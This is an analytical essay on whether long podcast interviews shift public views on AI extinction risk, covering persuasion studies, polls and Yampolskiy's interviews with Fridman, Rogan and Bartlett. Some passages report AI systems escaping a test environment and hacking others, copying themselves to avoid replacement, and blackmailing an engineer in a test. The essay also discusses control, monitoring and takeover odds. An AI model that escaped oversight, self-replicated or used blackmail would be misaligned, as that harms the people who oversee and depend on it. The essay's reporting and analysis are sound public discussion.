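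Their ranking covered channels that specialise in AI safety. They disagreed about whether Patel's belonged there and left it out. The poor result for long podcasts therefore applies to paying to make one, which is very different from appearing as a guest on an existing show. Suppose a guest's time is worth $5,000, and a 90-minute interview gets 9.21 million views, as Hinton's did. If people watch 12% of it on average, that is about 20,000 viewer-minutes per dollar before any weighting.

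Trazzi disputed the results. The ranking gave his TikTok account 18 viewer-minutes per dollar, but his own data implied 160. Abramovitch replied that he had asked for viewing time but received only view counts, so he had to estimate it. For channels without data, he assumed that people watch a third of each video, which Trazzi thought was about three times too high for podcasts. The ranking also credited the Future of Life Institute's podcast with all 17 million views on the institute's channel, although Trazzi counted only about 1 million for the podcast itself.

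The weights matter even more than the data. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's YouTube channel an overall weight of 0.2, while Trazzi proposed 2.7, which would make each minute worth over 13 times as much. Miles got a very high audience weight partly because about 50 people named him first when Abramovitch asked them about AI safety YouTubers. Most of them were at Mox, a workspace in San Francisco, or at a local social event, so they were unusually likely to know Miles.

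Abramovitch encouraged donors to put in their own weights, which is reasonable because they want different things. The more basic problem is that the measure only tracks attention, so a viewer who watches for an hour and finds the content ridiculous counts as much as one who is persuaded. Nobody tested viewers to set the fidelity weights, either. Campaigners already use the simpler version to raise money. Mox's *The Creator Fellowship* uses a figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to support a plan to pay twenty people to make videos for three months.

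### An hour at Harvard

The closest thing to a test of an AI interview was a March 2026 event at Harvard, where Nate Soares discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, answered questions from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions from the audience. The event resembled a podcast with a well-prepared host because Kestin raised objections, including the argument that models trained on human writing might be easier to align.

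For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked audience members before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which looks like a larger change, but a few people moving up one band can cause it. Most people, 54 of the 89, gave the same answer both times.

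People who knew less about the subject changed their minds more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

If podcasts work the same way, a general show such as Rogan's or Bartlett's should change the minds of a larger share of its listeners than Patel's. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose more than anyone else's, after about an hour on a difficult subject. The result for experts is based on only two people.

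The study has serious weaknesses. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author, and there was no control group. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and its starting average was about three times the 16% average in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Another 40 people answered the first survey but weren't matched to a second, and some may have left unconvinced. Participants answered the second survey minutes after hearing Soares, when some may have felt they ought to agree, and nobody asked them again a month later. The 6-point rise is therefore probably higher than the lasting effect of a similar podcast on ordinary listeners.

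### Headlines and real incidents

Researchers have run better experiments on shorter messages. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about extinction, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines.

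The extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect is small, but people only read headlines, which is more like scrolling past the titles of Bartlett's episodes than listening to one. The results suggest that those titles can affect people who never listen to the episodes.

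Hoes and Gilardi mainly set out to test critics' common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. They found no consistent sign of this. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Every group in that experiment considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe. This is good evidence that concern about extinction doesn't displace readers' concern about present harms, though the two topics may still compete for time in an interview, as jobs and extinction did on Bartlett's show.

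Reported effects are often much larger in smaller tests. In a pilot by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of people said that about three minutes of educational material had made them more concerned. But people's own reports of changing their minds are unreliable, because they can guess which answer the researcher hopes for.

The research firm Engagious used focus groups to compare reasons for worrying about AI. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt about a script as they heard it. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's system had escaped its test environment and hacked others, including Hugging Face. According to the firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*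 (2026), the account made catastrophe seem much more plausible. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident, and many were horrified.

Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script too, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. It still gives reason to doubt that an alarming admission from a lab leader will persuade everyone who hears it. Conservatives, who make up much of Rogan's audience, may learn more from a guest who explains what an AI system did.

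### What political podcasts and videos do

An interview may persuade people because they trust the host, and that trust can take months to build. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of repeated exposure to creators during the 2024 election campaign. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Others followed non-political creators or received no recommendations. Some participants could earn $20 every two weeks by answering quizzes about the videos, and they watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator.

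Participants who followed the progressive creators moved left on policy by about 0.1 standard deviations compared with those who followed non-political ones, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. When the researchers let participants direct donations, the share going to liberal rather than conservative causes was about 10 percentage points higher.

Creators who rarely discussed politics changed participants' views about as much as those who discussed it constantly, although they made far fewer political videos. Participants also considered them more trustworthy. This suggests that an occasional AI episode on a show about comedy or careers could have more influence per minute than another episode of a show devoted to AI. However, participants followed these creators for five months, and most of the creators published less than 20 minutes a week,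 whereas someone who listens to Bartlett interview Russell hears one long argument once.

Ash and colleagues studied a real long-form podcast, but the topic was politics. Local UFC events shifted young men's primary votes by roughly two points but increased their listening to Rogan only slightly. An event raised the share of young men who played his content on a given day by just under half a percentage point compared with other groups. Over 150 days, that adds up to less than one extra listening day per young man. Either the few who tuned in were very easy to persuade, or the events also affected voting in some other way.

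Surveys of existing listeners can't show whether a podcast changed their views or attracted people who already leaned that way. In a national survey of 1,600 adults, listening to Rogan predicted a vote for Trump in 2024 better than anything except having voted for him in 2020 (Petrova, 2026, *Listening to Joe Rogan was a stronger predictor of a Trump vote*). People who were already moving towards Trump may have started listening because they liked what Rogan said. The same problem would affect a survey that found Bartlett's listeners unusually worried about AI.

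A proper experiment on an AI interview would be affordable. Researchers could pay participants to watch an interview, showing half of them Hinton on Bartlett's show and the other half Bartlett interviewing someone about business, then question both groups immediately afterwards and again three months later. They would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. At $20 per person, this would cost around $63,000, half of what 80,000 Hours spent on one AI video, by Abramovitch and Chen's figures.

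### Why comments are a poor guide

Comments are much easier to collect, but nobody seems to have studied them systematically for AI interviews, for instance by counting how many people in a random sample say they changed their minds. Commenters can also be unlike most listeners. After the Bankless episode, some readers of Pope's reply could cite Yudkowsky's older debates with Christiano, whose name most of the episode's audience probably didn't know.

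Very few viewers like or comment on a video. Trazzi considers a video with 50 likes and 20,000 views suspicious because the ratio is 20 to 40 times too low, which implies that an ordinary video gets one like for every 10 to 20 views. Commenting takes more effort than liking. People who comment tend to feel strongly, and the same person may comment several times. A comment saying "this terrified me" is evidence that an interview can frighten someone, but even a thousand such comments wouldn't show what a typical viewer thought.

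### What polls can and can't show

Polls published after Coxon's resignation in September 2026 found that many Americans feared extinction, but it is hard to tell how much opinion had changed. The table's 2023 result comes from Kestin and Soares, and its 2025 result comes from SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The two September 2026 results come from Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

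| Date | View | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | 70% of voters | Kestin and Soares |
| October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% of adults | SmarterArticles |
| Mid-September 2026 | AI could end humanity | 63% of Americans | Common Dreams |
| Late September 2026 | Somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% of adults | Quinnipiac University Poll |

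The last three rows come from different questions, so the apparent 20-point rise in a year may not reflect a change in opinion. Someone could be "somewhat concerned" about extinction while putting the chance of it at only 5%. News reports add to the confusion. On the same day as the Common Dreams article, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of people as seeing a "moderate risk", perhaps in the same poll.

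Repeated poll questions are more informative. In late September 2026, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The result doesn't suggest that the September alarm changed people's general view of AI, though a question about daily life might miss a rise in fear of extinction.

The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. This pattern would be surprising if podcasts were the main cause, because Rogan's audience leans right. Trump's support for rapid AI development seems a more likely explanation, since it gives his opponents a reason to worry and his supporters a reason not to. Podcasts could still have had some effect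 on conservatives, whose concern might otherwise have fallen.

Other events between 2023 and 2026 could also have changed listeners' views. Hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots and saw them improve, newspapers and television covered the same warnings, and AI systems caused real incidents. People who are already worried are also more likely to choose an episode about extinction.

National polls are also too imprecise to detect the effect of one interview. Even a remarkably successful interview that made a million of its 5 million American adult viewers worry about extinction for the first time would raise the national figure by only about 0.4 percentage points. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The combined effect of dozens of interviews might be large enough to show up, but no poll could separate it from other influences on public opinion.

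Quinnipiac's results also suggest that the guests have had limited influence. Only 24% of Americans have at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies, even though those leaders have spent many hours being interviewed by friendly hosts. And 52% worry more about people using AI to do harm, while 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own, the danger that Yudkowsky and Hinton mostly talk about.

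### From belief to action

Most Americans already support regulation. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. When asked about the pace of development, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reports that more people prefer slowing down to stopping. In Engagious's first round, people supported all six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so advocates may not need to convince anyone of the extinction argument to win support for safety rules.

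*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, who ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. In a separate test on 1,063 people, messages about extinction were the least effective at mobilising people in every demographic group, while messages about jobs and children did best. The researchers, who work in campaigning, suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate a superintelligence to their own lives.

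The last reason is the most convincing. If people avoided the subject of death, Hinton's interview would hardly have drawn so many viewers. The test also took place before the Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a real example. But the test does support Bartlett's and Douthat's decision to start with jobs, as long as they leave enough time for the rest.

In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, watching videos for five months changed participants' opinions and donations but didn't make them more likely to vote, join a protest or take part in politics in other ways. American turnout was unusually high in 2024, which left less room for an increase. Still, a single interview about AI probably won't lead many listeners to protest, since months of regular viewing didn't have that effect.

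A few listeners may go on to work in AI safety. Three of the people Abramovitch spoke to said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos, and Trazzi has met several researchers who first heard about it on his podcast. These are anecdotes, and they might have found the subject anyway. But an interview that persuades one talented engineer to change careers could matter more than one that slightly worries a million people, and neither a poll nor a count of viewer-minutes would show the difference.

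## Does the long interview favour nuance or spectacle?

An interview can leave opinions unchanged and still explain its subject well. It is nuanced if the guest states the conditions and uncertainty attached to each claim, and if somebody answers objections and corrects errors. Spectacle is fear or surprise that the argument doesn't support. A terrifying interview isn't necessarily spectacle, because a sound argument can have a terrifying conclusion.

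Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a good test because he presented his case for near-certain extinction to Fridman in June 2024, Rogan in July 2025 and Bartlett in September 2025. The comparison is imperfect because AI improved a lot in those fifteen months, and Rogan told Yampolskiy that he wanted his own interview because the Fridman one had scared him.

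### One guest, three hosts

Lex Fridman Podcast's *Roman Yampolskiy* (2024) lasts 2 hours 23 minutes. Rogan's episode lasts about 2 hours 14 minutes and has an automatic transcript in Speak's *#2345*. The Diary Of A CEO's *These Are The Only 5 Jobs That Will Remain In 2030* (2025) lasts an hour and a half.

| | Fridman | Rogan | Bartlett |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title | "Dangers of Superintelligent AI" | The guest's name | Promises the only five jobs left in 2030 and "Proof We're Living In a Simulation!" |
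| First question | How likely is superintelligent AI to destroy human civilisation? | When did you start working on this? | What mission are you on? |
| Typical objection | AI improves in steps, so people will see danger coming | China will build it if America doesn't | Why not unplug it? |
| Simulation theory | A chapter of about 7 minutes | About 30 minutes in one stretch | In the title |

Bartlett's title is the clearest example of spectacle. Two months earlier, Yampolskiy had told Rogan that the idea of simulated worlds made sense as a theory but that he couldn't prove it by experiment.

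According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman began by telling listeners that the engineers he talks to usually put the risk from AI at 1 to 20%, whereas Yampolskiy put it at 99.99% with more nines after it. When Fridman asked him for the odds, Yampolskiy asked over what period, and Fridman chose a hundred years.

Fridman then spent much of the interview objecting. He said there was a big gap between a chatbot doing something unintended and an AI killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with the system's abilities: a spell checker fails by misspelling a word, but a system that can affect everyone can harm everyone. Fridman said he hadn't seen AI do significant damage yet, and expected people to wake up when it did. Yampolskiy thought small disasters might work like vaccines, because people would notice that a disaster that killed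 twelve people hadn't ended the world, and carry on.

Both men made good points. When Yampolskiy said that released systems had hidden abilities, Fridman asked for an example, and Yampolskiy gave only a hypothetical one about Chinese poetry. Yampolskiy also said cars kill 100,000 Americans a year, and Fridman soon used the right figure, about 40,000. But Fridman doubted that companies were trying to build AI that makes its own decisions, and thought much of the talk was marketing. Yampolskiy was closer to the truth on this point, since companies now sell agents that work for hours by themselves.

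Rogan raised objections too, but he usually accepted the first answer. He mentioned that Andreessen considered such fears exaggerated, and he brought up China. Yampolskiy replied that it doesn't matter who builds a superintelligence if nobody can control it, and they moved on. About twenty minutes in, Rogan asked why his guest was freaking him out already. He said he had tried hard to believe the optimists, but their case "doesn't resonate".

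Rogan pressed Yampolskiy much harder on simulation theory than on whether everyone was going to die. Yampolskiy argued that people will one day run billions of simulations containing conscious minds, so any given mind is probably in one. Rogan reasonably asked, at least four times, why people shouldn't assume they live in the period before anyone has built such a simulation.

The two hosts also handled suffering risks differently. Yampolskiy uses the term for futures in which people would rather be dead. Fridman asked whether anyone in history had tried to maximise human suffering, since most people who do terrible things think they're doing good. Yampolskiy cited people who kill for effect, such as school shooters. When Rogan asked what he pictured, Yampolskiy described an operation on children with severe epilepsy in which surgeons disconnect half the brain and leave it in place, and compared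 it to endless solitary confinement. Rogan asked if AI might do that to the human race, and Yampolskiy said it was possible. He gave no reason to think this horrifying outcome was likely, and Rogan didn't ask for one.

Some errors also went uncorrected. Yampolskiy told Rogan that about 12,000 computer scientists had signed a letter calling AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons. He seems to have combined two documents from 2023. The pause letter had many thousands of signatures but didn't make that comparison, and the statement that did had hundreds. Rogan said a version of ChatGPT had started copying itself to other servers when it learned it would be replaced, and Yampolskiy didn't challenge it. The model did this in a small share of runs of a test that researchers had set up to see whether it would. Rogan was more careful about a model that had blackmailed an engineer, and explained that researchers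 had planted the information it used.

Bartlett asked about unplugging AI, as many listeners would. Yampolskiy replied that nobody can switch off a computer virus or the Bitcoin network. That is a good answer for a system that has already spread, but the largest models still need data centres, so there may be a period when unplugging would work if anyone recognised the danger soon enough.

### Is control impossible?

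Yampolskiy compares a safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. His argument, which he explained most fully to Fridman, goes roughly like this:

1. Tests can catch an AI lying, but they can't show that it never will.
2. A mathematical proof would be better than a test, but engineers can prove things only about small, fixed programs. A superintelligence would keep learning and rewriting its own code.
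3. Any software that checks the AI also needs checking, and so does the software that checks that.
4. The system has to stay safe forever, and people don't get a second chance if it fails.

He told Rogan that if an AI makes a billion decisions a minute and gets one in a billion wrong, then "in ten minutes, you are screwed".

The usual reply, Yampolskiy told Rogan, is that everyone knows no software is perfectly safe. People fly in aeroplanes whose safety nobody can guarantee. He answers that a plane crash doesn't kill everyone, so a superintelligence has to meet a higher standard.

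That is a good reason to demand more safety, but it doesn't make extinction nearly certain. His calculation works only if almost any mistake could be fatal. At his rates, an AI would make about 53 million mistakes in a century, and nobody knows what fraction of them would be fatal. If it were one in a million, extinction would be practically certain, but if it were one in a billion, the chance would be about 5%.

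Mistakes also might not be random. An AI that wanted to escape human control would look for a fatal flaw, while one that wanted people to stay in control would help to fix it. Most of the danger therefore depends on what the AI wants, which the impossibility of perfect software doesn't determine. Yampolskiy told Rogan, correctly, that computer scientists normally study the worst case, but doing so doesn't show how often the worst case will happen.

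He was more cautious with Fridman than with Rogan about how much he had proved. He told Rogan that every part of the problem was unsolvable. He told Fridman that one of his papers covers about fifty impossibility results that "may or may not be relevant", and that the field doesn't have enough people to find out.

Near the end, Rogan asked about the tiny chance of survival that Yampolskiy allows, and Yampolskiy said it was the chance that his proofs were wrong. Yet he had told Fridman that mathematicians sometimes find errors in theorems accepted for hundreds of years. When Fridman asked what gave him hope, he had also said, "I could be wrong. I've been wrong before." Someone who believes that can't reasonably put the chance of a flaw in his own argument at one in a thousand or less. Suppose the argument has a 10% chance of failing, and the risk of extinction if it fails is 20%. Even if extinction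 is certain when the argument holds, the total risk is 92%. That is still terrible, but it leaves an 8% chance of survival, which is 80 times the chance that a 99.9% risk leaves.

Neither host noticed the contradiction. Fridman at least asked how Yampolskiy might turn out, a hundred years from now, to have been wrong. The answers included a disaster that stopped production of advanced chips, a safer kind of AI that doesn't use neural networks, and friendly aliens.

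### Do AI leaders expect to kill everyone?

In the first minute or so of Rogan's episode, Yampolskiy said the heads of AI companies were all "on record as saying this is gonna kill us". According to Speak, he put their p(doom) at 30%. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* quotes him as saying 20 to 30% and reports that many leading voices in the industry "quietly believe" it. The article thus turned a checkable claim about public statements into one about private beliefs, which nobody can check.

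The public statements support only part of what he said. Some leaders had named alarming odds, but they had not all said that AI would kill everyone. Musk had told Rogan the risk was 20%, and in 2023 Amodei had given a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation. Altman and Pichai had acknowledged the danger without giving a number, and LeCun, then still at Meta, put the risk below 1%.

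Yampolskiy later attributed the 30% to surveys of machine-learning experts. In the largest survey then available, run by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, the average estimate was about 16% and the median was 5%. Rogan could have checked this in a minute. The correct figures would still have alarmed his audience, since half of the researchers thought their field had at least a 5% chance of causing extinction or something similarly bad.

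### What "10%" leaves out

Asking guests for a p(doom) takes ten seconds, makes vague guests commit to an answer, and lets listeners compare them. But most guests on these shows have answered without saying what time period their estimate covered.

| Guest | Show and date | Answer | Event | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sam Altman | Fridman, March 2023 | "Some chance" | AI kills everyone | None given |
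| Paul Christiano | Bankless, April 2023 | 10–20% | Catastrophe from misaligned AI | None given |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Fridman, June 2024 | 99.99%, in Fridman's words | AI destroys human civilisation | 100 years |
| Elon Musk | Rogan, February 2025 | 20% | Annihilation | None given |
| Sundar Pichai | Fridman, June 2025 | No number; risk "pretty high" | Catastrophe for humanity | None given |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Bartlett, June 2025 | 10–20%, "just gut" | Human extinction | None given |
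| Roman Yampolskiy | Rogan, July 2025 | 99.9%, in Rogan's words | People fail to control superintelligence | Unlimited |
| Demis Hassabis | Fridman, July 2025 | No number; "not zero" | Catastrophe for humanity | None given |
| Jensen Huang | Rogan, December 2025 | "Extremely unlikely" | AI takeover | None given |
| Paul Christiano | Patel, November 2026 | Closer to 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year |

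Suppose one guest means a 10% chance of an AI takeover in the next year, and another means a 10% chance of extinction in the next century. If the second guest's risk is spread evenly, it comes to about 0.1% a year. The first guest thinks a disaster in the coming year is about a hundred times as likely as the second does, although a clip of each would show the same number. The first guest may also think many people would survive a takeover.

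Almost any risk looks like certainty over an unlimited period. If the chance of losing control of AI were 1% every year, the cumulative chance would reach 99.9% after about 690 years. Rogan heard 99.9% as a forecast about his own future, but Yampolskiy explained it as "another way of saying we can't control superintelligence indefinitely". Yampolskiy expects trouble much sooner, but listeners can't tell that from the number alone.

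The guests' predictions also depend on what people do. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he saw no good outcome *if* people create general superintelligence. He has no objection to narrow AI, which solves one kind of problem, such as how proteins fold, and he thinks it could provide most of the benefits. Someone could accept his 99.99% and still think humanity will probably survive, because they expect governments to stop companies from building general superintelligence. Pichai called the underlying risk high but was optimistic, because he expected humanity to unite against the danger as it became obvious.

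Even experts' estimates of AI risk can depend on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and asked another how likely the same outcome was to happen because humans couldn't control the AI. The second event is only one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median answer was 10% for the second question and 5% for the first.

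Hosts could address Hassabis's objection to giving a number by asking exactly what would happen, by when, and whether the guest assumes anyone would try to prevent it. Fridman and Yampolskiy settled the outcome and the timeframe in about ten seconds.

### What more time allows

The best argument for long interviews is that a host can follow an objection through several rounds. Fridman suggested building an AI that constantly doubts itself, much as Russell has proposed. Yampolskiy replied that doubt could backfire. If he were unsure that Fridman's cameras were recording, he would want a second camera, then a third, and eventually turn the whole world into cameras. Fridman answered that a doubtful machine would also doubt that plan. Yampolskiy said that would depend on how much the machine valued the recording compared with not destroying the universe. A news interview would probably have ended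 with the camera example, but after about a minute Fridman and Yampolskiy had reached the real difficulty, which is giving the machine the right values.

A long conversation also gives guests time to concede points. When Fridman said the dangerous systems might be decades away, Yampolskiy said he could live with that if it was their only disagreement. The complete recording lets anyone check what a guest said and confirm that Yampolskiy never mentioned "quiet" beliefs.

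A long interview doesn't guarantee nuance. Rogan had almost as much time as Fridman and spent some of it on lottery winners, climate protesters and how much Coca-Cola Warren Buffett drinks. The extra time helped when the host used it to ask a question again.

It also produces claims faster than anyone can check them. If Yampolskiy made one checkable claim a minute on Rogan's show, and each took fifteen minutes to check, the job would take over 33 hours. For *Audible reckoning* (2023), Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution searched transcripts of 36,603 episodes from 79 political podcasters for claims that fact-checkers had rated false. More than 70% of the podcasters had shared at least one. She couldn't count false claims that nobody had checked, so the true share may be higher. Her method would also miss most of what guests say about superintelligence, because fact-checkers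 can't rate a forecast.

Rapport is a problem mainly when the host already agrees with the guest. Fridman was friendly throughout but still disagreed with Yampolskiy, though he told him that much of the disagreement was devil's advocacy. Rogan opened by asking himself why he believed people like Yampolskiy, but didn't try to answer the question.

### Would a debate be better?

Interviewers often attribute their toughest points to someone else. In *The News Interview* (2002), the sociologists Steven Clayman and John Heritage describe how journalists cite critics so that they can press a guest without taking sides. Fridman did this when he read Yampolskiy a post in which LeCun argued that people build AI and therefore control its risks, then asked him to make the case for and against it.

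Yampolskiy said he couldn't make the case for LeCun's view. He said developers no longer design AI but grow it like an alien plant, and find out afterwards what it can do. That describes language models well, but LeCun had already conceded to Fridman that nobody can control them. The two men actually disagreed about whether a more controllable kind of AI could replace language models. LeCun wasn't there to point this out, and Fridman didn't, although LeCun had explained it to him.

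A debate lets critics respond directly, but it has its own drawbacks. At the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it. The share of the audience that agreed fell from 67% to 64%. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 90% could both vote yes to that motion, so the result is a poor measure of what people believed. Formal debates also reward speakers for winning, which makes concessions like Yampolskiy's less likely.

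Patel's conversation with Kokotajlo and Erdil avoided both problems. It had no debate motion or vote, so the guests lost nothing by agreeing with each other. This format requires two willing guests and a host who knows the subject. When a critic can't come, the host can play the guest a short clip of the critic speaking, as Bartlett did when he played Hinton a clip of Musk.

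## Should safety advocates accept unsympathetic or unprepared hosts?

Patel's guests can expect a host who has read their work. Many other invitations come from hosts who haven't, and a few come from hosts who think the subject is ridiculous. An unprepared host doesn't know enough to catch a guest's mistakes, so those mistakes reach the audience. An unsympathetic host rejects or mocks the guest's position before the interview begins, so the guest risks ridicule. Advocates argue mostly about the risk of ridicule, although mistakes are easier to prevent.

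### When the host doesn't know the subject

The Bankless hosts admitted they didn't know enough to disagree with Yudkowsky. A guest may enjoy going unchallenged, but the recording stays online. Max Winga, who does outreach to online creators for ControlAI, warns in *You're an AI Expert—Not an Influencer* that opponents will search hours of podcast transcripts for a slip and keep repeating it after the guest has apologised. Yampolskiy's remark to Rogan about a letter with 12,000 signatures is the sort of thing they would look for.

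*Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage*, an advocate's post from April 2023, treats mistakes as much less serious. It argues that newcomers won't notice if a guest describes an alignment technique wrongly, because they will remember little beyond the claim that AI could kill everyone. That is probably true of most listeners, but a lobbyist reading the transcript would notice the error.

A guest can do part of an unprepared host's job. She can send him the best objections to her position a week ahead, raise the strongest one herself if he doesn't, and email corrections for the show notes afterwards. An advocate willing to do that has little reason to turn down a friendly host for not knowing the field.

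### The case for going anyway

*Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage* came out soon after the pause letter, when AI risk was suddenly in the news, and urged advocates to go on "any news outlet that will have them". Its model was Pete Buttigieg, a small-town mayor who took every interview he could get in the 2020 Democratic primary and later became transport secretary.

The post relies partly on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. According to the post, this repetition should help even when the coverage is meant to debunk the claim. But an audience that keeps hearing that AI risk is a cult's obsession should find that more believable too.

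Another guess in the post is that fewer than a quarter of news pieces would be hostile, so friendlier ones would soon outweigh a bad first impression. If a quarter were hostile and someone came across four at random, the chance that all four were hostile would be about 0.4%. But podcast listeners return to the same host every week rather than choosing at random, so if he mocks the subject, they will mostly hear mockery. That makes the post's argument less reassuring, though it also gives advocates a better reason to go on the show, because a guest may be the only person that audience ever hears answering him. The post doesn't go that far, since it makes an exception for reporters who have already treated AI safety as a joke.

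MIRI adopted a similar policy for its own reasons. It couldn't easily measure which channels worked, so it planned to keep using all of them, including podcasts (MIRI, 2024). It also planned to say bluntly that governments should shut down development of the most advanced AI, even if some people "discounted or uninvited" its staff as a result. It thought a softer message wouldn't produce strong enough laws, and that plenty of other groups were already offering one.

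Under this policy, MIRI's staff had appeared on both left-wing and conservative outlets by mid-2026. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) lists long interviews that Soares gave to Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, and Americano, a podcast from the conservative magazine *The Spectator*. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, appeared on Fox News. Soares also joined a panel debate chaired by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who closed it by backing a treaty to ban superintelligence. MIRI chose these highlights itself, so they show what an appearance can achieve but not how often one goes badly.

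### Parties, fringes and colleagues

Winga worries most about politics. He argues that an advocate who takes sides in an unrelated dispute loses part of the audience and gives opponents an excuse to dismiss everyone else in the field. One of his examples is Hinton, who joked at a public event with Senator Bernie Sanders that anyone who wanted to invade the Capitol only had to talk other people into it. Sanders paused, said "Okay" and changed the subject. Winga thinks Sanders wanted Hinton there as a scientist and could see the joke hurting Hinton's credibility. A partisan podcaster would encourage such jokes throughout a two-hour interview.

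A bad interview can harm people who took no part in it. One of Winga's readers points out that over 100 British politicians have signed ControlAI's statement on extinction risk. A lobbyist who wanted those politicians to withdraw their support could show them a clip of an advocate they had never met looking foolish.

Other readers thought Winga's advice was outdated. One argued that experts who stuck to their subject had failed to persuade people about vaccines and climate change, while influencers now sway elections. Winga replied that advocates should try to win over influencers of many political persuasions while remaining non-partisan experts themselves. By that standard, an advocate can go on a partisan show as long as she stays non-partisan.

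Hosts who agree with an advocate can cause even more trouble of this kind. Soares has given an interview on War Room, the podcast of Steve Bannon, who distrusts the AI industry. In May 2026 Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to vet AI systems before their release, although Mills reported that most of the White House wanted to keep regulation light. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. But the newspaper noted that these allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

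Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychologist and longtime critic of AI development, told the National Conservatism conference in September 2025 that AI developers were "betrayers of our species" and "apostates to our faith". *The Verge* quoted those lines, and readers of the forum LessWrong argued about them under the heading *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. Miller objected that his talk had also covered extinction and the arms race with China in some detail. It had, but speakers who use lines like those should expect reporters to quote them.

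One reader, dr_s, doubted that such allies would last. If conservatives mainly dislike "woke" chatbots, a company can satisfy them with a conservative chatbot, which does nothing about extinction. dr_s also expected many of Trump's supporters to follow him if he told them AI was good. Miller asked how many of them dr_s had talked to. The May 2026 letter partly supports Miller, because its signatories openly disagreed with the White House. It has no bearing on dr_s's moral objection that allying with people who ignore the rule of law makes an advocate complicit.

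These alliances attract suspicion from several directions. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an attack from the right, calls the campaign group Humans First a front for left-wing effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and careers. Spitfire News attended a Humans First event where the audience was mostly liberal and the organisers were from the left, and drew attention to a former War Room correspondent in the back corner who had voted for Trump.

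Some commenters on *Keep Chasing AI Safety Press Coverage* feared instead that listeners would hear that AI was powerful and miss that it was dangerous. They pointed out that people worried about safety had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This objection was serious in early 2023 but is weaker now, because governments and investors already know that AI is powerful.

### Six experiments on answering science deniers

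Nobody seems to have tested what happens when AI safety researchers go on hostile shows. The closest evidence is a 2019 paper by the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch, which reports six online experiments on public discussions with people who deny established science. They analysed answers from 1,773 people in Germany and the United States. Five experiments were about vaccination and one was about climate change.

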